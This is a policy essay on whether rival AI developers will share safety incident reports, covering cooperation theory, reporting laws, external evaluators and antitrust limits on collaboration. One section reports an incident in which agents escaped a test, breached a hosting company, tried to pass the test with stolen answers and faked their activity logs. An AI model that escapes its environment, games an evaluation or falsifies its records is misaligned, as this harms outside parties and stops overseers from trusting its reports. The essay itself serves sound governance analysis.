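In a coordination problem, the parties mainly want to avoid a particular bad outcome, as drivers at a crossroads want to avoid a collision. They may disagree about which solution is best, but once they have settled on one, nobody gains by departing from it. Stein calls such an arrangement self-enforcing in a strict sense, because a party that departs from it immediately harms itself, without the others having to punish it. In a collaboration problem, the parties want to reach an outcome that each is tempted to undermine. The prisoners' dilemma is the standard case. These problems require more formal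 arrangements that can detect cheating and ensure compliance.

Developers face both coordination and collaboration problems. Agreeing on a common format for incident reports is largely a coordination problem. Developers may argue over whose format to use, but once they have settled on one, a developer that insists on its own has to convert every report it receives. Deciding whether to file a report that could embarrass the company is a collaboration problem, because each developer does best by keeping quiet while its rivals are candid. A consortium could therefore agree on definitions, templates and secure channels, and its members could still share very little.

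Stein also doubted that repeated play alone would produce cooperation. He noted that states can disappear, so they do not treat the game as endless, and that the stakes are often so high that fear of exploitation leads them to defect unless they have an agreement. A developer that expects one company to win the race within a few years might reason the same way.

### A worked example with six developers

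In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Axelrod and Keohane argued that cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap, how many players there are, and how much expected future dealings affect choices made now, which they called the "shadow of the future". Future dealings matter more when the parties plan further ahead and when they can quickly and reliably learn what the others have done. With more players, cheating is harder to trace, and nobody may have a reason to punish it.

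This invented example is much simpler than any real exchange, but it shows how these conditions work together. Suppose *n* developers exchange incident reports every quarter. Each developer gains *b* from every rival's report and loses *c* by filing its own, through embarrassment, legal risk or lost secrets. If one withholds its reports, the others find out after *L* quarters and exclude it permanently. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next quarter. It is lower if a developer is impatient or thinks the exchange may soon break up.

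A developer that always reports receives (n−1)b and pays c in every quarter. Adding up all future quarters, with each worth d times the one before, gives a total of

((n−1)b − c) / (1−d).

A developer that withholds receives (n−1)b without paying anything, but only for L quarters, and then gets nothing. Its total is

(n−1)b × (1 − d^L) / (1−d).

Reporting pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−d) and cancelling the common term leaves the condition

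d^L ≥ c / ((n−1)b).

The left side shrinks as detection gets slower or as members give less weight to the future. The right side is the cost of reporting as a share of what a member receives from everyone else. For six developers, with b set at 1, the longest detection delay at which reporting is still worthwhile is as follows.

| Cost of reporting | d = 0.9 | d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 8 quarters | 2 quarters |
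| c = 4 | 2 quarters | Reporting does not pay, even if detection takes 1 quarter |

With c at 2, the required value is 2/5, or 0.4. A discount factor of 0.9 leaves 0.43 after eight quarters, which is enough, but only 0.39 after nine. With c at 4, the required value rises to 0.8, and a discount factor of 0.7 falls short after a single quarter. If the numbers are right, these developers report out of self-interest and don't need to like or trust one another.

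Slow detection is the weak point, because the detection time L is likely to be long for the events a company most wants to hide. In the invented case, the hosting firm could discover the break-in and tell others, but the two earlier near misses are recorded only in the developer's logs. If no outsider will ever see those logs, L is in effect infinite and d^L falls to zero, so the developer will not report the near misses if reporting has any cost. An auditor with access to the logs could shorten L. So could employees who move to a rival or speak to the press, though no consortium can count on them. Members can also lower the cost of reporting. At a discount factor of 0.9, cutting that cost from 4 to 2 lets the exchange survive a detection time of two years instead of six months, so legal protection or careful removal of names could partly make up for weak monitoring.

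The example is unrealistically favorable to the theory in some ways. Real companies can report incidents that do them little harm to disclose and hide the damaging ones, which is harder to detect than reporting nothing. A larger n makes the condition easier to meet, because each member has more reports to lose, but Axelrod and Keohane would expect a larger group to take longer to catch a member who cheats.

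Permanent exclusion may also be an empty threat. Keohane notes that many regimes reserve some benefits for members, as the International Energy Agency does with oil in an emergency, and developers could likewise reserve safety warnings. But a developer cut off from warnings is more likely to have a serious accident, and the public or the government might blame the whole industry. The other developers would therefore have a reason to keep warning it, whatever it had done.

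### Relative gains

In the example, each developer cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a realist, objected to that assumption in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that states also worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others, because today's partner may use its larger share against them later. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and k measures how much the gap matters to it. Even a state that is sure its partner won't cheat may refuse a deal that benefits it if the partner would benefit more, so better monitoring doesn't answer this objection.

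Regime theorists had accepted part of the point. Krasner wrote that regimes cannot matter where states try only to maximise how much more they gain than others. It was still unclear how common such situations are.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem is severe mainly when two states face each other alone, and fades quickly as the number of states grows. To illustrate why with the six developers, suppose that c is 2 and that each company cares *only* about its position relative to its rivals. A developer that withholds its reports is 3 ahead of each rival every quarter until they catch it, because it avoids a cost of 2 and denies each of them a report worth 1. Once it is excluded, the other five keep exchanging reports and each gains a net 2 a quarter, so the developer falls behind all of them. At a discount factor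 of 0.9, reporting is still the better choice if detection takes no more than four quarters, compared with eight when developers ignore relative position. With only two companies, exclusion ends the exchange for both, so a company that withholds never falls behind and has no reason to report, however quickly it would be caught.

Snidal's reply is weaker when two companies are far ahead of the rest and watch mainly each other, or when members gain unequally. A root-cause finding from the leader may be worth much more to the company in second place than to anyone else, which the example doesn't cover because its six developers are equal. If reporting costs 4 instead of 2, companies that care only about relative position will not report.

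In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell models states that ultimately care only about their own welfare. Whether a rival's larger gain threatens them depends on what the rival could do with it. If war would do an attacker little enough harm to be a real option, a state that gains more can use its advantage to attack, which makes cooperation difficult. The same states can cooperate when war would be too harmful to consider.

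AI developers obviously care about relative gains, so it is more useful to ask whether a rival could use the shared information against the sender. A rival can't do much to the sender with a warning about a faulty network setting, whereas test results and root-cause findings can help it compete. If Powell's argument holds, developers would exchange warnings steadily but be very reluctant to share results and root causes. They would also be more reluctant as a lead becomes more decisive, a possibility that also features in formal models of AI races.

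### The argument applied to AI companies

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, applied much of this reasoning to AI companies. They looked beyond data sharing and asked when companies would keep investing enough in safety, expecting others to do the same. Competition could turn this into a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each has a reason to cut corners and move faster.

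In their model, a company estimates the probability that its rival will cooperate. It then compares the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting. They derive five factors that favour cooperation:

- high trust, meaning confidence that others will cooperate
- shared upside, a large benefit when everyone cooperates
- low exposure, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others do not
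- low advantage, a small gain for a company that exploits the others' cooperation
- shared downside, a large loss when nobody cooperates

These five conditions closely match those that Jervis (1978) identified for states in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. Only the first concerns trust, and the other four can reduce how much of it a company needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer values the outcome at 4 if it and its rival are both careful, 3 if it cuts corners while its rival is careful, 2 if both cut corners, and 0 if it alone is careful. It should be careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above two-thirds. If a consortium raises the value of being careful alone from 0 to 1, a chance above one-half is enough. This illustrates the institutional view, because the developer can reasonably take the risk even though its rival is no more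 trustworthy than before.

This result depends on the numbers chosen, though. In this version a developer prefers to be careful when its rival is, which is not true in a prisoners' dilemma. Askell and colleagues note that repeated dealings can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a game more like this one, because future rewards and retaliation change the value of each choice. They therefore think one-off games make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. But they warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-off game, which would mean a lower discount factor in the six-developer example.

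In their account of trust spirals, trust and incentives reinforce each other. When a company reveals more about its intentions and conduct, others have more reason to expect it to cooperate, so cooperating is less risky for them. Their cooperation then gives the first company more reason to trust them. The spiral can also run downwards, when one company's visible loss of trust leads the other to withdraw too. On this account, some forgiveness is therefore valuable, so that an error or a misunderstanding does not end cooperation for good. The permanent exclusion in the worked example would be a bad rule by this standard, because a company could lose its place forever over a late report.

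Askell and colleagues recommend that companies increase openness gradually, since a small step offers less temptation to cheat than full disclosure. Institutional design and growing trust then work together, much as Adler and Barnett describe, though Askell and colleagues' argument requires only that the companies' expectations of each other change.

Askell and colleagues are least convincing on relative gains. They list an "unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses" among the misconceptions to correct. Yet they assume that the first company to develop a system gets at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledge that a close race makes cooperation harder. Under those conditions, a company may be right to worry about its position.

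The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out other complications. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and they may invest too little in safety without realising it. The model also assumes that each side fully understands what the other says and does, but in practice nobody may be able to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement.

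## The view that outside authority and verification must come first

Only the developer's own logs record the two near misses in the invented case, so no rival would notice if it kept quiet about them. People who put outside authority first think competitors will share such records only when someone else can order them to, check that they have, or protect them from the consequences. They can accept that self-interest sustains an exchange of jailbreak warnings, which a recipient can test within minutes, but they doubt it will lead developers to share embarrassing information that outsiders could not otherwise discover.

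Mandatory reporting is also fairer to companies that disclose. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If every developer must report, the public has less reason to treat a report as a sign that one company is worse than the rest.

### Self-regulation under the threat of law

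A government can change what companies do before it passes any law. Political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy, meaning that companies regulate themselves because they expect the government to step in if they don't. Fritz Scharpf, who coined the phrase, argued in *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994) that negotiations within an existing hierarchy or network can escape some of the limits of both pure bargaining and pure command.

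In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "hierarchy" for legislative and executive decisions, which can include threats or inducements to companies. How companies respond to a threat depends on how likely they think legislators are to carry it out, and in what way. If a company expects a law to cost it 10 and thinks the law has a one in five chance of passing, it should be willing to spend up to 2 on a voluntary scheme that would prevent it. If the chance falls to one in twenty, the limit falls to 0.5.

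Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's paper and PVC industries. The threat of legislation made both industries willing to regulate themselves. After they averted it, they carried out the agreements under only weak government pressure, and the two sectors performed differently because their market incentives differed. Members of a consortium of AI developers could similarly share data generously while a bill is pending and share less after it fails.

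California's experience partly fits this pattern. The Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It therefore made reporting compulsory.

A credible threat of legislation can also make self-regulation fail. Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes an attempt to agree on a standard freight container for Europe. Companies that combined road and rail transport negotiated in a small technical committee and reached a preliminary agreement in 1997. In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the design officially, and hinted that it might later subsidise or require its use. This gave canal, rail and deep-sea operators that had stayed away a reason to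 take part. Opponents lobbied the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, and the two bodies stopped the Commission from going further. Meyer concludes that companies with different interests usually agree only in small, exclusive groups, and that a threat of legislation draws in more parties with the power to block a deal.

This is a single case, and the Commission was threatening to impose one group's design on everyone, rather than to write rules if a group failed to act. An AI consortium would face Meyer's problem if a government made the consortium's incident definitions binding on start-ups and on developers whose models anyone can download. The problem would be much smaller if the law covered only the consortium's existing members.

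### What the reporting laws require

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the American duties come from state law. In early December 2026, two of the regimes below were in force, New York's was due to start within weeks, and Australia's was only a plan.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 |
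| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Annual safety reports, from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | Nothing routinely |
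| Australia, plan of November 10, 2026 | Frontier AI companies operating there | Undecided | "Rapidly" | Undecided |

Illinois's SB 315, which like New York's law takes effect at the start of 2027, also requires frontier developers to report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) adds that large developers there will need annual independent audits from 2028. As Arnold and Llerena note, all three states define a critical safety incident identically. It can be any of the following:

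- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

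New York's 72-hour reporting limit starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that takes three weeks to classify an event could therefore file later in New York than in California, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's. How quickly a company classifies events depends on its internal norms.

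A California incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act provides no way to share it with other developers, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. The annual summary must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, so it is unlikely to give an engineer at a rival company enough detail to correct a faulty network setting.

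The penalties are modest. Under the California Legislature's act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of these, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. More relevant to trust, the state can also fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. This gives rivals some assurance that the developer applies the norms it publishes, even though those norms differ from their own. The act also bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, which makes concealment riskier.

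European officials can learn more than they pass on. Arnold and Llerena observe that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Developers, however, have no duty to share lessons with each other.

The Australian government announced its plan after an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website. An official review of the incident made 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. The government accepted them, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that the definitions, thresholds and penalties are still undecided.

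### An incident below the threshold

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they injured no one and did limited financial damage. Jonathan Snow, an official at the California office that receives incident reports, told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

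Three of the act's four triggers require injury or mass harm, so only the one about deception could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet parts of that trigger. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, and their developer, OpenAI, had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. It was then unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to show. But the trigger also requires a material increase in the risk of catastrophe, such as mass casualties, and the breach did little damage.

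Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge such conditions without the information a report should provide. They would require reports of anything likely to change what officials believe about the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure, even if it harmed no one.

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, finds that current regimes do not reliably get incidents reported, have outsiders investigate them, or spread the lessons. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

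1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can trace an agent to the company behind it.
5. Specify which data developers have to preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which are legal promises not to penalise those who report under set conditions.
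7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, follow up on whether they do, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The July breach shows why several of these would help. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement that an autonomous agent had attacked it and OpenAI's disclosure that the agents were its own. Better attribution might have shortened the delay. OpenAI also set limits on the outside investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities well before that period. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An agency with legal powers would not have to accept such terms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed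 an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, along with mandatory, voluntary and public channels for reporting them.

Only the last of GovAI's recommendations would directly help the five rivals in the invented case. A regulator could remove the developer's name and send every company a description of the faulty setting, so none of them would have to trust the others. GovAI's proposal on near misses would also affect internal norms. A legal duty to report near misses needs a legal definition of the term, so the state would supply a common standard that the companies had not agreed on themselves.

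### Checking what companies disclose

An authority that receives a report still has to find out whether it is true and complete. Brundage, Avin and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2020 paper, which also proposed a neutral collector of incident reports. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that others can use evidence and argument to judge as more or less likely to be true. By this standard, rivals learn almost nothing from a developer's promise to take safety seriously. They can use a statement that it logged every run of a certain test, provided it lets an auditor read the logs.

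The paper suggested ten mechanisms. Some were institutional, such as outside audits, red teaming and bounties for finding flaws. Others were technical, such as audit trails of how a company built and used a system, and precise accounts of the computing power a project used. These were largely proposals in 2020, but by late 2026 two leading developers had let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

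Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

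Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners work for a government and have a legal right to be there, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Evaluators who depend on an invitation may hesitate to criticise the company that invited them, although Anthropic's lack of a veto makes it harder for the company to suppress what they find.

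METR's work at both companies is useful for competitors who want to exchange incident data. If its agreements allow the comparison, METR could judge whether the two classify an escape in the same way, or whether one reports fewer near misses because it records fewer. Neither company would have to show its logs to the other. They would still need to trust METR to judge accurately and to keep each company's secrets from the other.

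The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside checking to more companies, but on much vaguer terms. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. As the National Law Review explains, each company commits to internal controls over its models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the reports from both. The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or how auditors should test, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. Each company can therefore negotiate what its auditor sees and decide what to make public.

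The accord does have a faint shadow of hierarchy, since its text suggests that governments may eventually turn these steps into law. The White House has also added deadlines. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls that those auditors will check are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline. If the standards specify what each company has to log, government prompting could give the six competitors some common internal norms before they trust one another.

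### Reporting duties and candour

The Frontier Model Forum's brief warns that reporting duties could discourage voluntary sharing, and it raises other problems with compulsion. Broad definitions could produce so many minor reports that regulators miss the serious ones. Vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently, so nobody could compare their figures. Short deadlines may force a company to guess at causes before it has finished investigating. A reporting duty also does not give an agency the staff to act on the reports it receives.

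Legislators can design the law to meet some of these objections. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies first send a simple notice, then a full report once they have dealt with the event, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports. In 2026 California had the opposite problem from a flood of minor reports, because its threshold was so high that an attack on a real company fell below it. The worry that reporting laws will discourage voluntary sharing is harder to dismiss, although the Forum gives no example of AI developers withdrawing from an exchange because of such a law.

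Supporters of compulsion answer that worry with safe harbours, a bargain that aviation regulators have long offered to pilots. An invented example shows how such protection could work together with outside checks. Suppose a company bears a cost *c* if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it bears the ordinary cost of the event becoming public, *k*, as well as a fine *F* and extra damage to its reputation, *R*. If the chance of discovery is *p*, reporting is no more expensive than hiding when

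p ≥ c / (k + F + R).

Suppose c and k are both $10 million, the fine F is $1 million, the most that California allows, and the extra damage to the company's reputation R is $19 million. The company should report if it expects at least a 33% chance of discovery. If the fine were the only added penalty, that chance would have to be about 91%. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $4 million but gives nothing to companies that hide incidents, the required chance falls from 33% to 13%. As in the exchange among six developers, legal protection can partly make up for weak inspection.

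Legislators would have to decide how much legal protection to give companies that volunteer information. Complete immunity would let a reckless company escape punishment by confessing promptly. In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended narrower protections, which Piper Alderman describes as "limited use protections". These would restrict when authorities can use information a company volunteered to take enforcement action against it. The Australian government has agreed to explore such protections but has not committed to legislating them. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests but does not bar officials from using them against the company.

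Even a generous safe harbour would protect the developer in the invented case from only some of the risks it faces. The hosting firm could still sue the developer unless legislators also limited private claims, and a rival that received the root-cause finding could still use it to improve its own training.

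## The view that rivals should share little

Withholding a root-cause finding is the surest way to keep a rival from training on it. Two groups of critics have broader reasons for limiting exchanges between AI developers. Antitrust officials and opponents of monopoly worry that companies that meet to discuss safety will compete less, which would harm customers and smaller firms. Researchers who model technology races find that rivals may take fewer precautions once they learn how close the race is. Hardly anyone in either group objects to every exchange, and the two arguments count against sharing different kinds of data.

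### How an exchange could weaken competition

A developer that can't tell when its rivals will release their next models has to keep improving its own. Suppose six developers start sharing their unreleased models' safety test scores every month. One works out that nobody else will have a comparable model before spring, so it postpones its release and cancels a planned price cut. The others read its results and slow down too. Customers wait longer and pay more, even though the developers never agreed to anything. Companies can coordinate this way more easily when there are few of them, and only a handful build frontier models.

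Sharing may also harm safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has tried to make AI companies compete on safety. A company that has to give each new safeguard to its rivals gains less from inventing one and may spend less on developing them. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because a company also gains when its rivals avoid an accident that would discredit them all.

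American courts deal with such risks under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Felstead explains, they usually apply one of two standards. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether a particular agreement did harm or had a good justification. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An exchange of incident reports would probably come under the rule of reason.

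The outcome would depend largely on whether the reports contained competitively sensitive information, such as future prices, product strategy or details of particular customers. For AI developers, Felstead adds projected release dates to this list. He also warns that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer commercial plans that nobody meant to disclose. In the invented case, the unreleased model's forty-minute test result has commercial value, but the faulty network setting has none.

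The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases. So can state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Informal reassurance from a federal official therefore removes only part of a company's legal risk.

### The precedents in cybersecurity

Companies once had the same worry about warning each other of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the two federal agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the statement covered technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The agencies use such statements to explain how they intend to use their discretion. Judges in private cases may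 find them persuasive but aren't bound by them.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The exemption does not permit fixing prices, dividing markets or exchanging information about future competitive plans.

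Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months and later extended it to September 30, 2026. After that date the exemption holds only if Congress has renewed the Act again, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent AI exchange and for the industry centres that already swap threat data.

The Act's wording might cover part of the invented case. The agent escaped the test environment through a vulnerability and then broke into the hosting firm's systems, and security teams already report similar vulnerabilities and intrusions to each other. An account of how training led the agent to mistake a real server for a mock one looks less like a threat indicator. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant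 research, but thinks Congress should settle the matter with an express exemption for AI.

### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

Amodei's essay, published on September 12, 2026, proposed three steps to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. The first, placing outside evaluators inside each company, requires no agreement between rivals. In the second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would be legally difficult. In a footnote quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

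*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Reports differ on how much protection the companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes limited protection for developing joint safety standards, while *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

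Current and former officials were mostly sceptical, according to Mondaq's survey of their replies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep newcomers out. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, replied that existing law deals with dangerous and defective products and makes no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought the existing framework was adequate but was more accommodating, saying that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. He also alluded to the 2014 statement at a time when the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

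Private plaintiffs acted faster than the agencies. On September 21, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and several executives publicly endorsing the same idea may not count as one. But the suit came nine days after the essay, which supports the companies' view that talking about a slowdown carries legal risk.

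Congress had already considered a narrower remedy. Earlier in the year, senators had sought to add a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The effort, associated with Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, failed during negotiations, so developers had no special protection by the time Amodei's essay made the subject prominent.

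### Sharing data is different from agreeing to slow down

Much of the dispute concerned an agreed slowdown, which carries far more legal risk than exchanging incident reports. A court could treat an agreement to develop models more slowly as a restriction of output and rule it illegal without considering the safety argument. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow development with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is much easier to defend.

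Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and judges could not decide that competition was too dangerous for one profession. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to go through years of litigation to find out.

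He also points out that a pause works better if the companies commit to it, notify each other, check compliance and penalise anyone who breaks it, but that a plaintiff could use each of these steps as evidence of an unlawful agreement.

An incident exchange could become an agreement to pause if its members attached obligations to the reports. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers learn when a rival's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and then pause work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides independently whether to stop, considerable risk if they sign a contract to stop together, and a level of risk in between if they use a common auditor. The distinction matters in practice because METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can tell each company what it found at that company without much antitrust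 difficulty. If a failure at one obliged the other to stop work, the arrangement would look much more like a joint restriction of output.

Legislation would remove the problem, since companies that pause because a law requires it are not conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction two months after his first essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation and describes the steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them.

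### Felstead's case for clearer permission

Felstead accepts most of what the officials said about the law. In his 2025 paper, he writes that joint red teaming and sharing incident reports would be unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects. But he disagrees with the officials about the effect of leaving companies to judge for themselves what is legal. A developer under commercial pressure may decide that even a small chance of an investigation outweighs the benefit of helping its rivals, particularly if the public gets most of that benefit.

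Felstead would start from existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. Members that notify the federal agencies can also limit a plaintiff to its actual losses instead of three times that amount. The Act covers "the collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information", which would include much evaluation data. But the rule-of-reason guarantee applies only to people making or performing a contract. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output, and exchanges of prices, costs and sales that the project does not reasonably need. Felstead suggests a narrow amendment to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, subject to review.

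For information sharing, he favours an exemption like the one in the 2015 cybersecurity law. The Law Reform Institute drafted such a bill in May 2025, which would protect exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". The agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The bill's reach would depend heavily on how Congress defined "frontier model risk". A definition that covered escapes from test environments would protect most of what the developer in the invented case wants to send, but a very loose one could protect nearly any conversation that a company said was about safety.

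The two agencies could act sooner than Congress by issuing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included "safety zones", such as one for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market. Felstead recognises that the leading AI developers would not fit within such limits, so he wants a zone written for safety research. Ferguson dissented from the withdrawal, which suggests he could oppose an exemption and still support new guidance. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though Felstead considers this more onerous.

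Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly did not want a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance or prompt replies to companies that ask for a review. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too.

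The evidence that antitrust law deters safety sharing is fairly weak. Felstead relies mainly on developers' own requests for clarity, and companies have reasons to ask for protection whether or not fear of a lawsuit is stopping them. He suggests that antitrust worries may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their 2025 tests of each other's models to public models, but each company's wish to protect its secrets explains that choice at least as well. Clear guidance would still be worthwhile because it would take few resources and remove an excuse for companies that prefer not to share.

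### The charge that safety cooperation protects incumbents

Critics outside the agencies focused on who would gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to go public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to hold safety talks without one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford to comply with rules that established ones can easily meet. It describes open-source models as perhaps the greatest long-term threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

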